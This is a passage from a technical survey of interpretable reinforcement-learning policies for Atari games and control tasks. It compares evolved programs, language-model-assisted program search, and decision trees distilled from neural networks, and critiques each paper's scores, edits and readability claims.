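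The cause is partly that a program's fitness is its total score for a whole game, which doesn't show which of its actions were good. Suppose a game sends 100 enemies at the player, and a program that fires from the corner deals with 80. A mutated copy leaves the corner to dodge, succeeds about half the time, and deals with only 70. Selection discards it, although one or two further mutations might have produced a program that deals with 95. A method that learns from single steps, such as Q-learning, can credit the successful dodges and build on them.

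Simple policies are also easier for evolution to find. Mutation can produce a constant action by changing a few pointers, while a useful dodge needs several nodes that detect the enemy and a connection to the right action, and most of these parts don't help until the last one is in place. Wilson and colleagues describe the simple strategies as local optima, meaning that every small change makes them worse. They suggest rewarding programs for behaving differently from earlier ones, so that the search doesn't settle on the first decent strategy.

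Their Boxing program is an exception because it has to react to its opponent, advancing with a series of jabs until it has him pinned against the ropes. Wilson and colleagues call it more complex than the others and illustrate it with a picture of the match, whereas they print the programs' graphs for Centipede and Kung-Fu Master. The programs that are easy to explain are therefore mostly the ones that make little use of the screen, so they are weak evidence that a short program can be readable while making substantial use of images.

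### Teams, grids and changing conditions

In *Emergent Tangled Graph Representations for Atari Game Playing Agents*, Kelly and Heywood (2017) evolved programs that act on a coarser version of the screen, a grid of 42 by 32 tiles in which a single number describes the colours in each tile. In a *tangled program graph*, small programs form teams. Each program in a team computes a bid from a few of the tiles, and the highest bidder either supplies the action or passes the decision to another team.

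Kelly and Heywood tested this on 20 games in which the Deep Q-Network had fallen short of human play. Their graphs beat the network in 15 of them and a professional human tester in seven. In Battle Zone, four teams that used 11 percent of the tiles averaged 47,233 points, against the tester's 37,800. The graph for Ms. Pac-Man, however, has 111 teams and executes 1,036 instructions for an average decision. This is far less computation than a neural network needs, as Kelly and Heywood intended, but a person could hardly follow it. *Multi-action Tangled Program Graphs for Multi-task Reinforcement Learning with Continuous Control* (Vacher, 2026) extends the graphs to tasks with several continuous actions. Evolved programs have had trouble with such tasks. In an earlier comparison on simulated robots, which Vacher describes, they matched deep learning only when there were three actions or fewer.

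Some of the researchers behind the 2018 programs have since gone back to dividing the work. In the slides for a 2023 talk, Wilson (2023), in *Evolutionary Methods for Interpretable Control*, presents a version with an evolved encoder and an evolved controller. Its Bowling policy comes down to three rules:

- Press the button when the bowler is at position (5, 2).
- Press down once the ball is rolling.
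- Press up when the ball is at (4, 3) or (4, 5).

The positions are apparently cells of a coarse grid. Anyone can check rules like these by watching a few throws, which makes them much easier to check than rules based on the average value of a colour layer.

*Evolution of Inherently Interpretable Visual Control Policies* (2025) limits the size of the evolved graphs and builds them from simple, well-understood operations. It also explains the resulting policies for three Atari games in two ways, by applying the usual post hoc tools and by following the graph itself. Following the graph gave a more complete view of how the policy decides, as Rudin's argument implies. The comparison is useful because both explanations are of the same policy.

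Berghegger and colleagues, who made each policy play under several conditions during evolution, continued this work in 2026. Besides Pong and Bowling, they tested Freeway, the only one of the three games in which their average was below the human one:

| Game | Average | Best | Human average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 19.47 | 21 | 14.6 |
| Freeway | 26.09 | 28 | 29.6 |
| Bowling | 172.2 | 223 | 160.7 |

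Berghegger and colleagues drew *search trajectory networks*, which map many evolutionary runs together, to see where the search gets stuck. Each point is a group of similar solutions that some run visited, and arrows show the moves from one group to the next. A point with arrows leading in from many runs and few leading out is an attractor. These maps are the evidence for the strong local optima that Berghegger and colleagues report. Wilson and colleagues could only infer such optima from their finished programs.

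Varying the conditions should help against timed routines, but it does nothing against a policy like the one for Centipede, which works equally well under all conditions. This matters in Freeway, where a chicken has to cross a busy road as often as possible and a player who holds the joystick up will get across repeatedly without looking at the traffic. The score of that constant policy would be a better baseline for the newer method's 26.09 than the human average. The 2018 programs averaged 28.2 in Freeway, 20 in Pong and 85.8 in Bowling, so the newer method has a clear lead only in Bowling, although some of the older scores may depend more on luck.

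### A language model in place of random mutation

Random mutation is not guided by any knowledge of roads, balls or enemies, so evolution would have to assemble a ball detector from parts that are useless on their own. A language model that writes code can produce a working one in a single step. In *Multimodal LLM-Assisted Evolutionary Search for Programmatic Control Policies*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2025) therefore kept the evolutionary loop but had a language model write the offspring. They tested this method, MLES, on LunarLander, which supplies eight named quantities, and on CarRacing, which supplies an image.

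For CarRacing, a round of the search works like this:

1. The software picks parents from a pool of 16 programs. The chance of picking the program with rank r is proportional to e^(−cr), so the best programs are picked most often.
2. It writes a prompt with a description of the task, the parents' code and a short summary of the idea behind each. For some requests it adds a picture of how the parent drove.
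3. The language model, GPT-4o-mini, returns a new Python function.
4. The function drives on four training tracks. Its score is the average percentage of the track that the car covers.
5. The 16 programs with the highest scores stay in the pool.

The model receives four kinds of request. The first is for a program totally different from its parents, and the second is for a new program based on an idea the parents share. In the third, the model has to describe the picture, find the parent's weaknesses and revise its logic. The fourth is similar but is for changes to numerical settings, such as a threshold. A run uses 2,000 requests, which cost about 42 cents for CarRacing.

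The picture is a map of the whole track with the car's path drawn on it. The software also marks the area the car could see at regular time intervals, so marks close together mean the car was driving slowly. The map comes from the simulator's internal coordinates, so the search uses information that the finished program never receives while driving.

Hu and colleagues show that a program can get a perfect score and still drive badly. On one track, a program evolved without pictures covered 100 percent of the course, but it ran wide in the last bend and needed a large correction to get back. A program from MLES had the same score and took a sensible line. The difference is obvious on the map. However, MLES still decides which programs to keep by score alone, and the pictures only affect what the language model writes next. A program that drives badly can therefore stay in the pool if its score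 is perfect.

### Scores on new tracks

The table shows the average percentage of the track covered, over five runs of each method. The test used ten tracks.

| Method | Training tracks | Test tracks |
|---|---|---|
| MLES | 98.07 | 96.36 |
| PPO | 99.21 | 94.55 |
| The same search without pictures | 89.81 | 79.29 |
| Deep Q-Network | 79.78 | 71.72 |
| Handwritten starting program | 17.77 | 17.62 |

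MLES and PPO, the standard deep learning method, performed about equally well. PPO did slightly better on the training tracks and slightly worse on the new ones, but Hu and colleagues don't report the spread of the test scores. In LunarLander, PPO's test score was 0.846 and MLES's was 0.819, on a scale where any score above 1 means landing safely every time.

The measure slightly favors MLES, because MLES selects its programs by the percentage of track covered, which the table reports, while PPO learned from the environment's own reward. That reward gives 1,000 points for a full lap, in proportion to the track covered, and subtracts 0.1 for every frame, so it also rewards speed. A car that covers 96.4 percent of the track in the usual limit of 1,000 frames would earn 964 − 100 = 864 points, short of the 900 needed to solve the task. A slow car can therefore score a high percentage in the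 table, and these percentages can't be compared with the 914 points of the agent that looks at ten patches.

MLES also had help from its prompt, which lists the colours of the road, grass, car and kerbs, and warns that the car has powerful rear-wheel drive and shouldn't accelerate in sharp turns. The program also receives the car's speed as a number, so it doesn't have to estimate it from the image, but the networks received the speed too.

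Averaging the outputs of all 16 programs in the final pool raised the CarRacing test score from 96.36 to 97.92. The programs evidently make different mistakes. But understanding the averaged policy would require reading all 16 programs and working out how their outputs combine.

### How much the pictures help

Hu and colleagues removed parts of the method to find out which ones matter. The averages below are from three runs on the training instances.

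| Version | CarRacing | LunarLander |
|---|---|---|
| Complete method | 98.70 | 1.090 |
| No requests for a totally different program | 87.53 | 1.093 |
| No requests for a shared idea | 89.04 | 1.082 |
| No revision of the logic from a picture | 86.71 | 0.997 |
| No change of settings from a picture | 84.77 | 1.020 |
| Neither kind of request with a picture | 83.16 | 0.629 |
| No summaries of the programs' ideas | 88.80 | 1.038 |

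They regard the drop in LunarLander, from 1.090 to 0.629, as strong evidence that the pictures help. The handwritten program that the search started with also scored 0.629, so this version made no progress. But the two kinds of request that show the model a picture are also the only ones that ask it to improve an existing program, and without them it can only write new ones. The drop may therefore show that small repairs are essential, whether or not the model sees a picture.

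The comparison with the older search method, which uses no pictures but does ask for repairs, is a fairer test. It scored 1.053 in LunarLander, close to the complete MLES. In CarRacing it scored 8 points lower than MLES on the training tracks and 17 lower on the new ones. The pictures therefore seem to matter a lot for driving and little for landing. This makes sense because LunarLander's state is easy to describe in words, while it is hard to tell from a list of coordinates how a car takes a bend.

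A smaller experiment in LunarLander supports the same conclusion. Hu and colleagues took five pools of programs with room for improvement and ran two generations of repairs with different kinds of feedback. The best program improved by 1.2 percent with no feedback on behaviour, 3.6 percent with a written list of positions, 2.4 percent with a picture alone, and 4.4 percent with a picture and an instruction to analyse it. The written list gave most of the benefit, and the instruction mattered about as much as the picture itself.

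### Reading the racing program

The best CarRacing program fits on a page. Like the evolved pipelines, it first extracts a few quantities from the image and then decides, although nobody told the model to divide the work that way. Without its comments and unused lines, it amounts to this:

```
road = pixels with brightness from 60 to 200
band = middle third of the rows, middle half of the columns

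if the band contains no road:
    brake fully
otherwise:
    steering = (average column of the road in the band - 24) / 24
    throttle = 1                 if speed < 1
               1 - |steering|    if |steering| > 0.5
               0.05              otherwise
    brake    = 0.1               if |steering| > 0.6 and speed > 2
               0                 otherwise
```

The band is 48 columns wide, so column 24 is its centre. If the road pixels have an average column of 30, the steering is (30 − 24)/24 = 0.25, a gentle turn to the right. The car aims at the middle of the visible road ahead, which is a sensible way to drive and easy to understand.

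The program tells road from grass by brightness alone, which the score of 96 doesn't show. It converts the image to hue, saturation and brightness (the largest of the three colour values), but its limits for road allow every hue and saturation. According to the prompt, the road is grey with all three values near 102, and the grass is green with a largest value near 204. The upper brightness limit for road is 200. If the picture were about 2 percent darker, the grass would count as road, the average column would be in the middle of the band, and the car would drive straight ahead whatever the track did. Running the program on the version of CarRacing with changed colours, in which the ten-patch agent lost little, would be a quick way to test this.

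The program also contains a correct description of the grass as green, but no later line uses it. One short change would exclude those pixels from the road and remove the weakness. A third description, for the kerbs, is also unused, and it can't match anything because it requires hues of 180 and above in a format where they end at 179.

The throttle code is stranger because it makes the car accelerate hardest in turns, despite the prompt's warning against this. The code adds 0.05 to the throttle under a comment that reads "gradual increase on straights", but the program sets the throttle to zero at the start of every step, so it is always 0.05 on straights. In a bend with a steering value of 0.6, the throttle is 1 − 0.6 = 0.4, eight times as much. This probably does little damage because the car is slow to begin with, and the score, which counts only distance covered, doesn't penalize slow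 driving.

Another rule is meant to keep the car from stalling. If the previous action was a full brake and the car has almost stopped, the program sets the throttle to at least 0.5. But it leaves the brake fully on if there is still no road in the band, so a car that stops on the grass would probably stay there.

The summary that accompanies the program describes steering that adapts to the car's speed and previous actions, but the steering formula uses neither. A reader who trusted the summary and the comments would misunderstand how the car drives. The published explanation of the Bowling tree is similarly misleading.

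In the paper's only readability check, Hu and colleagues asked 20 graduate students with a background in computer science to review the programs. The students said they could understand the code and found the detailed comments particularly helpful. This is encouraging, but it only shows how well the students thought they understood the code. Those who relied on the comment might well have been wrong about how much throttle the car uses on a straight road. Comments written by a language model are a post hoc explanation, even inside an inherently interpretable program.

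A person can find all of these faults by reading the code, and most take a line or two to repair. Nobody could find and repair faults this way in the PPO network for this task, which has 4.5 million parameters. Hu and colleagues suggest that experts could edit a program by hand, or describe a fault in plain language, and return the program to the pool for further evolution.

### Stronger models

Hu and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini, which was already a small model at the time. With the newer GPT-5-mini, the search reached a perfect 100 on the CarRacing training tracks and needed only 346 requests to match what the older model had achieved in 2,000. The difference was largest when the search started without a handwritten program. In LunarLander, the older model then reached 0.667 and the newer one 1.013. But when the search started from the handwritten program, GPT-5-mini scored 1.065 in LunarLander,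 below the older model's 1.090.

More recent projects give the language model more freedom and far harder games. In *Learning Beyond Gradients*, OpenAI's coding agent Codex, running on GPT-5.4, wrote rule-based policies with no neural network. Its Breakout program improved from 387 points to 507, then 839, and finally the maximum of 864. The evolved programs of 2018 had averaged 13.2. In VizDoom, a first-person shooter, a program that applied ordinary image-processing functions to the screen averaged 557 over ten games in a battle scenario, with a minimum of 440. The project also ran 342 searches across 57 Atari games, three per game for each of two kinds of observation.

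*Code to Control* (2026) reports a similar advantage in six Atari games, with 120 calls to a language model in total. Its controllers scored higher than PPO in all six games when PPO trained for 100,000 steps, which is very little for that method. They still scored higher in three games when PPO trained for many more steps.

Results like these weaken the idea that programs can't handle images. They provide less evidence that the programs are readable, since a program that a coding agent has revised many times may be long, and a high score gives the agent no reason to shorten it. MLES doesn't limit length either, whereas Cartesian genetic programming can use at most its 40 nodes.

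In *Think Offline, Act in Real Time* (2026), a language model revises the program's code only between games, using a record of the last attempt. During a game the code is fixed and must choose an action from live screenshots every 200 milliseconds. The program can store its estimates of what is on the screen, so it can track movement, which Custode and Iacca's trees can't do.

These programs may also call ready-made visual services. If such a service is a neural network, people can still read the rules that choose the action, but not the step from pixels to named objects. Hu and colleagues recommend this arrangement for complicated scenes, with a pretrained network for vision and transparent code for control. It is close to Custode and Iacca's pipeline, but its vision module is unreadable, so it is even more important to check that module's output against the screen.

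## Trees copied from neural networks or trained by gradient

Evolution has to find a good policy from scores alone. A neural network that already plays well provides much more information, because it gives an action for any state. *Distillation* trains a simpler model to copy the network's actions. This turns reinforcement learning into ordinary classification, and good algorithms for building classification trees have existed since the 1980s.

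### Learning to recover from mistakes

The simplest way to copy an expert is to let it play, record each state with the action it chose, and fit a tree to the recording. This tends to fail. A good Pong expert keeps its paddle near the ball, so the recording contains almost no states in which the two are far apart. Eventually the tree makes a mistake that puts it in such a state. It has few relevant examples there, so its next action is little better than a guess and may move the paddle even further away. If a tree agrees with the expert in 98 percent of the recorded states but never recovers from a mistake, it has only about a 30 percent chance (0.98⁶⁰) of getting through 60 decisions.

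DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation", is an algorithm that Stéphane Ross, Geoffrey Gordon and Andrew Bagnell published in 2011 to solve this problem:

1. The expert plays some games, and the software fits a first tree to its choices.
2. The tree plays, and its mistakes lead it into states that the expert would have avoided.
3. The software asks the expert which action it would take in each of those states.
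4. It adds the new examples to the old ones and fits a new tree to all of them.
5. After repeating steps 2 to 4 several times, it keeps the tree that plays best.

The later trees therefore learn from the situations that trees get into, including how to get out of them.

### What a mistake would cost

DAgger counts every disagreement with the expert equally. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) uses what is essentially a corridor to show how this can fail badly. The expert walks left and turns off just before the end to collect a reward of, say, 300. A copy that always walks left disagrees with the expert only at the turn, so it looks nearly perfect by the number of disagreements, but it earns nothing. A copy that always walks right disagrees almost everywhere, yet it collects a reward of just under 300 at the other end.

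Their algorithm, VIPER, therefore gives each state a weight that reflects what a mistake there could cost:

w(s) = V(s) − min over a of Q(s, a)

Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and then following the expert, and V(s) is the expected return from following the expert from state s onward. The weight is the difference in Q between the expert's action and the worst action. In Pong, when the ball is flying away, the values of up, stay and down might be 0.80, 0.79 and 0.80, which gives a weight of 0.01. When the ball is about to arrive, the values might be 0.9, −0.6 and −0.9, which gives a weight of 1.8.

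In each round, VIPER draws a new training set from the collected examples in proportion to these weights, so the second state is 180 times as likely to appear as the first. It then fits a tree with CART, a standard algorithm that picks one test at a time from the top down. The weighting lets VIPER use a small tree's few tests on the states that matter most.

The weight is a rough measure because it is based on the worst action, not the one the tree would take by mistake. If up and stay are equally good and only down loses the point, the state gets a high weight even though confusing up with stay does no harm. Some experts, such as PPO networks, produce probabilities instead of Q-values, and for those Bastani and colleagues use the logarithm of each action's probability. They also prove that weighting improves on DAgger's guarantee, which allows losses to grow with the square of the game's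 length. However, the proof assumes a kind of learner that does not include trees, so it motivates VIPER but does not apply to it.

In Pong, the expert was a Deep Q-Network that played from images and averaged a perfect 21.0. The tree instead received the ball's position and velocity, and its own paddle's position, velocity, acceleration and jerk (the rate of change of acceleration), which other software had extracted from the images. After 80 rounds of ten games each, the tree also averaged 21.0. The table gives the size of the smallest tree that reached a given score with each method.

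| Score in Pong | VIPER | DAgger |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31 nodes | 127 nodes |
| 20 | 127 nodes | 3,459 nodes |
| 21 | 769 nodes | 7,967 nodes |

VIPER's trees are much smaller, but one with 769 nodes still has 384 tests and 385 leaves. A person can follow the path to one action but could hardly take in the whole policy. A tree with a sixth of the nodes already scores 20, only one point less. VIPER's trees are also larger than they need to be for their scores, according to *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023).

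Bastani and colleagues wanted trees mainly so that software could check them. They distilled a 31-node tree for a toy version of Pong with one paddle and no opponent, and it survived all 250 steps in each of 50 test games. A solver then searched every allowed starting position and found a fault that those games had not revealed. The tree could lose from at least one position because the paddle swings back and forth when the ball starts near the edge. They added one test at the top of the tree, and the solver proved that the repaired version never loses.

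They could not do the same for the Atari game because they had no equations for its dynamics. They could still calculate how far the inputs can shift before the tree changes its action, and at five random states this distance ranged from 0.5 to 2.8. If these distances are in pixels, errors as large as those INSIGHT's vision network makes in Pong would often be enough to change the action.

### How a tree revealed the Pong shortcut

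VIPER's Pong tree could not have relied on the opponent's paddle, which was not among its inputs. Other agents did rely on it, and researchers discovered this by reading a tree. In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) built agents called SCoBots that work in three stages. The first lists the objects on the screen. The second calculates quantities from them, such as the vertical distance between two objects or the speed of one. The third chooses an action from these quantities alone. For the third stage, PPO trains a network with two layers of 64 units, which VIPER then distils into a tree.

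Delfosse and colleagues followed the tree's path for a frame of Pong and found that it tested the vertical distance between the two paddles and largely ignored the ball. This seemed odd, so they examined the opponent's movement and found that its paddle follows the ball's height with a small delay. In 100,000 frames of random play, sampled every tenth frame, the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle had a correlation of 99.6 percent. The opponent's paddle may even be a more dependable guide than the ball, which flickers on the screen.

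They then tested trained agents, without retraining them, on two altered versions of the game. In one, the opponent plays normally but is invisible. Both the SCoBots and ordinary networks playing from images fell to about the level of random play (−20.7). In the other, the opponent stands still after returning the ball until it next needs to move, so its position is a poor guide to where the ball is going. Policies that depend on that position do badly there too. The second test is fairer because agents have seen a motionless paddle before. An agent that has never seen a game without an opponent might do badly in the first test for reasons other than relying on the opponent's position.

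Saliency maps of the networks had not revealed the problem, because they highlighted the ball and both paddles, which looks like a sensible basis for a decision. The tree showed which quantity it compared with which cutoff, but not why the comparison worked. The researchers learned that only by studying the game.

Removing the opponent from the list of objects and retraining the agent fixed the problem. The new agent could play with the opponent visible or invisible, and it averaged 17.5 in the normal game, compared with 17.2 before. A second fix was to add a reward for keeping the paddle level with the ball, which also produced agents that didn't rely on the opponent. This reward sped up learning too, because a beginner then made a winning shot about every 820 steps instead of every 2,230.

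### Guidance and its side effects

Delfosse and colleagues tried two kinds of guidance, removing inputs and adding rewards. The table shows average scores over three training runs in games with sticky actions.

| Game | SCoBots, no guidance | SCoBots, guided | PPO from images | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 17.2 | 17.5 | 16.4 | 14.6 |
| Boxing | 97.1 | 69.0 | 90.3 | 4.3 |
| Bowling | 106.6 | 137.4 | 102.2 | 160.7 |
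| Freeway | 32.8 | 32.9 | 33.6 | 29.6 |
| Kangaroo | 2,777 | 4,050 | 790 | 3,035 |
| Seaquest | 1,055 | 2,411 | 837 | 20,182 |
| Skiing | −23,004 | −6,530 | −23,004 | −4,336 |

Delfosse and colleagues conclude that their agents perform at least as well as deep networks, but the networks they used for comparison were not strong. All the agents trained on 20 million frames, and the PPO network scored 790 in Kangaroo, compared with 13,297 for the same network in the version without sticky actions.

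Guidance helped most where the game's own reward is misleading or comes late. In Kangaroo, a mother is supposed to climb to her captive joey, but punching monkeys on the ground floor earns more points, so unguided agents stay there and punch. With a reward for progress towards the joey, the agents completed the level. In Skiing, the points for passing between pairs of flags arrive only at the end. Named quantities make extra rewards easy to write, but people can still write the wrong one. The first extra reward in Skiing, for being close to both flags, taught the agent to stop between them, so Delfosse and colleagues had to add another for speed.

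In Boxing, however, guidance lowered the average score from 97.1 to 69.0. The researchers had removed the objects' speed, velocity and previous positions from the inputs, so the tree could no longer tell how the opponent was moving, which may explain the lower score.

All these agents received their objects from *OCAtari*, which reads the console's memory. To imitate a worse detector, Delfosse and colleagues hid 5 percent of the objects and added noise of three pixels to the coordinates. Only the Kangaroo scores fell noticeably. But they ran this test on agents whose third stage was still a neural network, so it doesn't show that the trees would tolerate the same errors. The trees might well do worse, given how little it took to change the action of VIPER's Pong tree.

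### Six tests for Pong

Without the relations, the SCoBots' trees did worse in six of the nine games, while the networks did significantly worse in only one. A network can subtract one coordinate from another internally, but a tree that compares single inputs with cutoffs can't. To decide whether the ball is above a paddle that can be at any of 156 heights, such a tree could divide the heights into ten strips. It would use nine tests to find the paddle's strip and one more in each strip to compare the ball with the strip's middle, for a total of 19 tests, with errors of up to eight rows. A single test on the difference between the two heights gives the exact answer.

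Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, used this idea in INTERPRETER. It gives the tree every coordinate and the difference between every two coordinates, distils a neural expert into the tree with DAgger or VIPER's weighted version of it, and prints the result as a short Python program. Seaquest's 172 object features produce 14,706 differences, too many to fit in the computer's memory. INTERPRETER therefore first drops any feature that never changes, such as the horizontal position of a paddle in Pong, which leaves 54 features and 1,431 differences in Seaquest.

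Each run fitted ten trees and kept the best, which took a few minutes on a laptop processor. With 64 nodes, the trees matched or beat their experts in six of eight Atari games with sticky actions. With only 16 nodes, they beat the experts in Asterix, Pong and Space Invaders. Choosing the best of ten trees by score may partly explain why a tree can outperform the expert it copies. Trees without differences never came close to the experts in these games, even with many nodes. No tree matched the expert in Tennis, and the trees failed to control two simulated walking robots, Hopper and Walker2d.

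The Pong program has six tests. This suggests that the limit on tree size was not what held back Custode and Iacca's evolved pipelines in Pong with random frame-skipping, although the type of randomness differs.

Kohler and colleagues also contradict one of VIPER's main results. In the original Pong, trees of the same size scored about the same on average whether or not training weighted states by how harmful a mistake would be. They suggest several reasons, including that their trees can test differences and that they limited the number of leaves instead of the depth. Perhaps weighting matters less when a tree can express the right rule in a few tests, because it then has tests left for the unimportant states.

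One of the six tests in the Pong program used the opponent's height. Kohler and colleagues replaced `Enemy.y` with `Ball.y`, and the program played the normal game as well as before and no longer lost points when the opponent stood still. Fixing the same problem in the SCoBots had required retraining. The edit worked because the two heights are always nearly equal, so the test's cutoff still worked. If the opponent had always stayed 20 rows below the ball, the cutoff would have had to change too.

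Readable policies made two more edits possible. In Seaquest, a submarine is meant to rescue divers, but the game rewards shooting enemies, and both the expert and its copy left the divers under water. One new line at the top of the program, which sends the submarine up once it has a diver on board, raised the share of games with at least one rescue from 18.6 to 98.5 percent. In Tennis, Kohler and colleagues distilled one 32-node tree for each side of the net and added a test to choose between them. The pair did better than a single 64-node tree.

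### Equations in place of a tree

INTERPRETER and the SCoBots start from the emulator's memory, whereas Luo and colleagues' INSIGHT, whose vision network was described earlier, starts from pixels. INSIGHT's decision module is a set of equations that combine the object coordinates by addition, multiplication, squaring and cubing into a score for each action. A penalty on the weights pushes most of them to zero, which keeps the equations short.

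The equations are also copied from a neural network, but one that is still training. The neural policy learns from the game's rewards while the equations learn to predict its actions. The neural policy uses the vision network's internal activity, which carries more information than the coordinates do. The equations train only on states that the neural policy visits, which DAgger was meant to avoid, but the method still worked well on average over three runs.

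| Game | INSIGHT's equations | Network with the same design | Network on coordinates only | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 20.9 | 20.4 | 19.8 | 9.3 |
| Enduro | 844 | 677 | 934 | 310 |
| Q*bert | 16,979 | 17,879 | 13,269 | 13,455 |
| Seaquest | 2,666 | 1,805 | 1,411 | 20,182 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 3,043 | 2,737 | 2,257 | 15,693 |

The equations scored higher than the network of the same design in seven of the nine games tested, though often by less than the spread between runs. They beat the network that learned from coordinates in eight. The equations and this second network both choose actions from coordinates, so coordinates evidently hold enough information for a good policy but make it hard to discover one. Training with a better-informed guide avoids this problem. When Luo and colleagues left out the guide, scores fell in three of the five games they examined.

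The equations are harder to read than a small tree because a reader has to follow products and powers of coordinates from several frames through intermediate variables. Luo and colleagues had GPT-4 explain them, and at first it produced only empty remarks that the policy was complex and non-linear. Its explanations improved when they had it work through the equations step by step and gave it the gradients, which show how strongly each coordinate affects the chosen action.

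Kohler and colleagues suspect that such explanations come more from the language model's prior knowledge of the game than from the equations. There is some evidence against this for Pong. In GPT-4's explanation, the agent's decision depended more on the opponent's paddle than on the ball, which general knowledge of Pong would not suggest. This also agrees with what Delfosse and colleagues found in a different kind of policy. But GPT-4 was given the gradients, so the result shows that it can report a sensitivity correctly and is hardly evidence that it can interpret a polynomial.

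Emunds and colleagues doubt that readable rules should choose every button press, because complicated games need too many rules for a person to read. In their system, NEXUS, short rules choose between skills such as surfacing for oxygen or shooting an enemy, and a neural network carries out each skill. A person can tell from the rules what the agent is trying to do, but not how it chooses each button press.

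### "Feature 12"

The methods so far give the tree named quantities as inputs. Two related methods instead build trees on the outputs of a convolutional network. *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (Qian and Zhao, 2026) presents the first, which extends the SILVER framework from simple tasks with named inputs and two actions to Atari games. The network compresses four frames into 16 numbers. For every state, the method calculates each number's Shapley value, a measure from game theory of how much that number contributed to the choice of action, averaged over all the orders in which the numbers could have been added.

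They then group the states by the similarity of their Shapley values into as many clusters as there are actions, and look for a point on the border between each pair of clusters. Ms. Pac-Man has nine actions, so there are 9 × 8 / 2 = 36 such points. The trained network labels each point with an action, and they train a tree on the labelled points.

Qian and Zhao trace one decision. Feature 12 is 8,493.874, which is below 14,173.283, Feature 4 is 530.958, below 2,304.729, and Feature 2 is 5,753.206, below 6,694.608, so the tree selects action 7. As with the tree in *ReShap*'s human study, a person can follow this path without knowing what is happening in the game. A reader of such a tree would miss the Pong shortcut because they wouldn't know that Feature 12, say, followed the opponent's paddle. They would have to investigate the network with post hoc methods to find out, which a readable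 policy is supposed to make unnecessary.

Thirty-six examples are also very few for a whole game, especially when all of them are borderline cases. *ReShap*, a later method from the same group, drops the border points and trains on every state and action from 1,000 games played by the network. It still uses 16 unnamed features, but now uses Shapley values only to describe how much each feature matters.

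*ReShap* measures each copy's return and its *fidelity*, which is how often it chooses the same action as the network. Trees generally did better than linear and logistic regression, and linear regression was usually the weakest. Qian and colleagues call the copies' performance competitive. A copy can have high fidelity but low return, as in the corridor, where the copy that agreed with the expert almost everywhere earned no reward. This risk is greater for *ReShap*'s copies because their training states all come from the network's own games, without DAgger's second step.

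High fidelity can also be trivial. One of the networks for Ms. Pac-Man, trained with the A2C algorithm, chose the same action throughout its recorded games, so a "tree" with no tests would copy it perfectly. *ReShap* also prints pruned trees but reports the fidelity and return of the unpruned ones.

### Soft tests and what hardening removes

Distillation trains a tree to copy an expert that may be too complicated for it. Xiong, Chumpitaz-Flores and colleagues (2025), in *SPOT*, call the result an imitation gap. A small tree may waste tests on copying details of the expert's behaviour that bring no reward, when a simpler strategy would suit it better. Training the tree directly on the reward would avoid this, but a hard yes-or-no test has no useful gradient.

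A *soft* test gets around the problem by sending each state down both branches in proportion. For a test on whether an input d is above a cutoff c, the share that goes to the first branch is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(d − c)))

where k sets how sharp the test is. A small change in c now changes the output slightly, so gradient methods can adjust it. The difficulty comes at the end, when someone replaces the soft tests with hard ones to make the tree readable.

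A made-up tree for Pong with a single test shows what can go wrong. Let d be the number of rows by which the ball is above the paddle, with c = 0 and k = 0.2. The first leaf gives up a probability of 0.6 and stay 0.4, and the second gives down 0.6 and stay 0.4. The soft tree mixes them:

| Ball's height relative to the paddle | Up | Stay | Down | Soft tree's choice | Hard tree's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
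| 10 rows above | 0.53 | 0.40 | 0.07 | up | up |
| level | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.30 | stay | down |
| 10 rows below | 0.07 | 0.40 | 0.53 | down | down |

The soft tree produces three behaviours by mixing the outputs of its two leaves. In the hard version, each leaf keeps only its most likely action, so "stay" is lost and the paddle can never stay still. In a larger tree, every test can contribute to such mixtures. Soft tests also often weigh all the inputs together, and replacing one with a hard test on a single input discards all the other weights.

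Silva, Killian and colleagues (2019), in *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning*, trained soft trees by gradient and then extracted hard ones. They report that their approach equalled or beat a neural network in every domain they tried. They also report that the hard trees earned average rewards up to seven times as high as those of a tree trained on a fixed batch of data, a much weaker baseline. *Optimizing Interpretable Decision Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) warns that hard trees can perform much worse than the soft trees they came from.

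One solution is to use a hard tree during training. SYMPOL, the method of *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* (2024), uses hard tests whenever the tree chooses an action and treats them as soft only to calculate the gradient. This makes the gradient approximate, but the tree that acts during training is the same one that people read afterwards, so no performance is lost by hardening it.

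*Optimizing Interpretable Decision Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* presents DTPO, which repeatedly fits ordinary regression trees to improve a differentiable measure of the policy's quality. DTPO performed about as well as VIPER, and in four of 17 environments a tree method beat the neural networks.

SPOT doesn't use gradients. It requires a task with a finite list of states and known probabilities for every move between them. Starting from a random policy, it calculates the value of each state and how often the policy visits it. It then searches for the hard tree that would most improve on those values, giving more weight to states the policy visits often, and repeats the process with the new tree. Each search solves a *mixed-integer program*, an optimisation problem in which some variables, such as those that choose each test's input, must be whole numbers. The solver divides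 the possible trees into groups and discards any group that can't contain the best one. This guarantees the best tree for each round's problem, but not necessarily for the whole task.

An earlier method put the whole task into one such program and could handle up to about 10,000 states. SPOT is faster and can handle more states, but Atari games have far more. In Pong, the ball has about 25,000 possible positions (160 columns by 156 rows). Including the player's paddle position makes 3.9 million combinations, before counting the opponent or the ball's direction. No one has a table of the game's transition probabilities either.

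None of these direct methods appears to have been tried on images. Silva and colleagues, SYMPOL and DTPO all used inputs that were already short lists of numbers, and a tree trained by gradient on raw pixels would be as unreadable as one made any other way. These methods could still be useful in a pipeline. Custode and Iacca had to evolve their kernels partly because a hard tree passes no gradient back to the vision module. A tree trained like SYMPOL's does, so the reward could adjust both modules at once, as it does in INSIGHT. The kernels would need a smooth substitute for argmax, such as an average of all positions weighted by response, and training would need some way to keep the coordinates on their objects while the reward adjusted the kernels.

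## How the interpretability of a policy is measured

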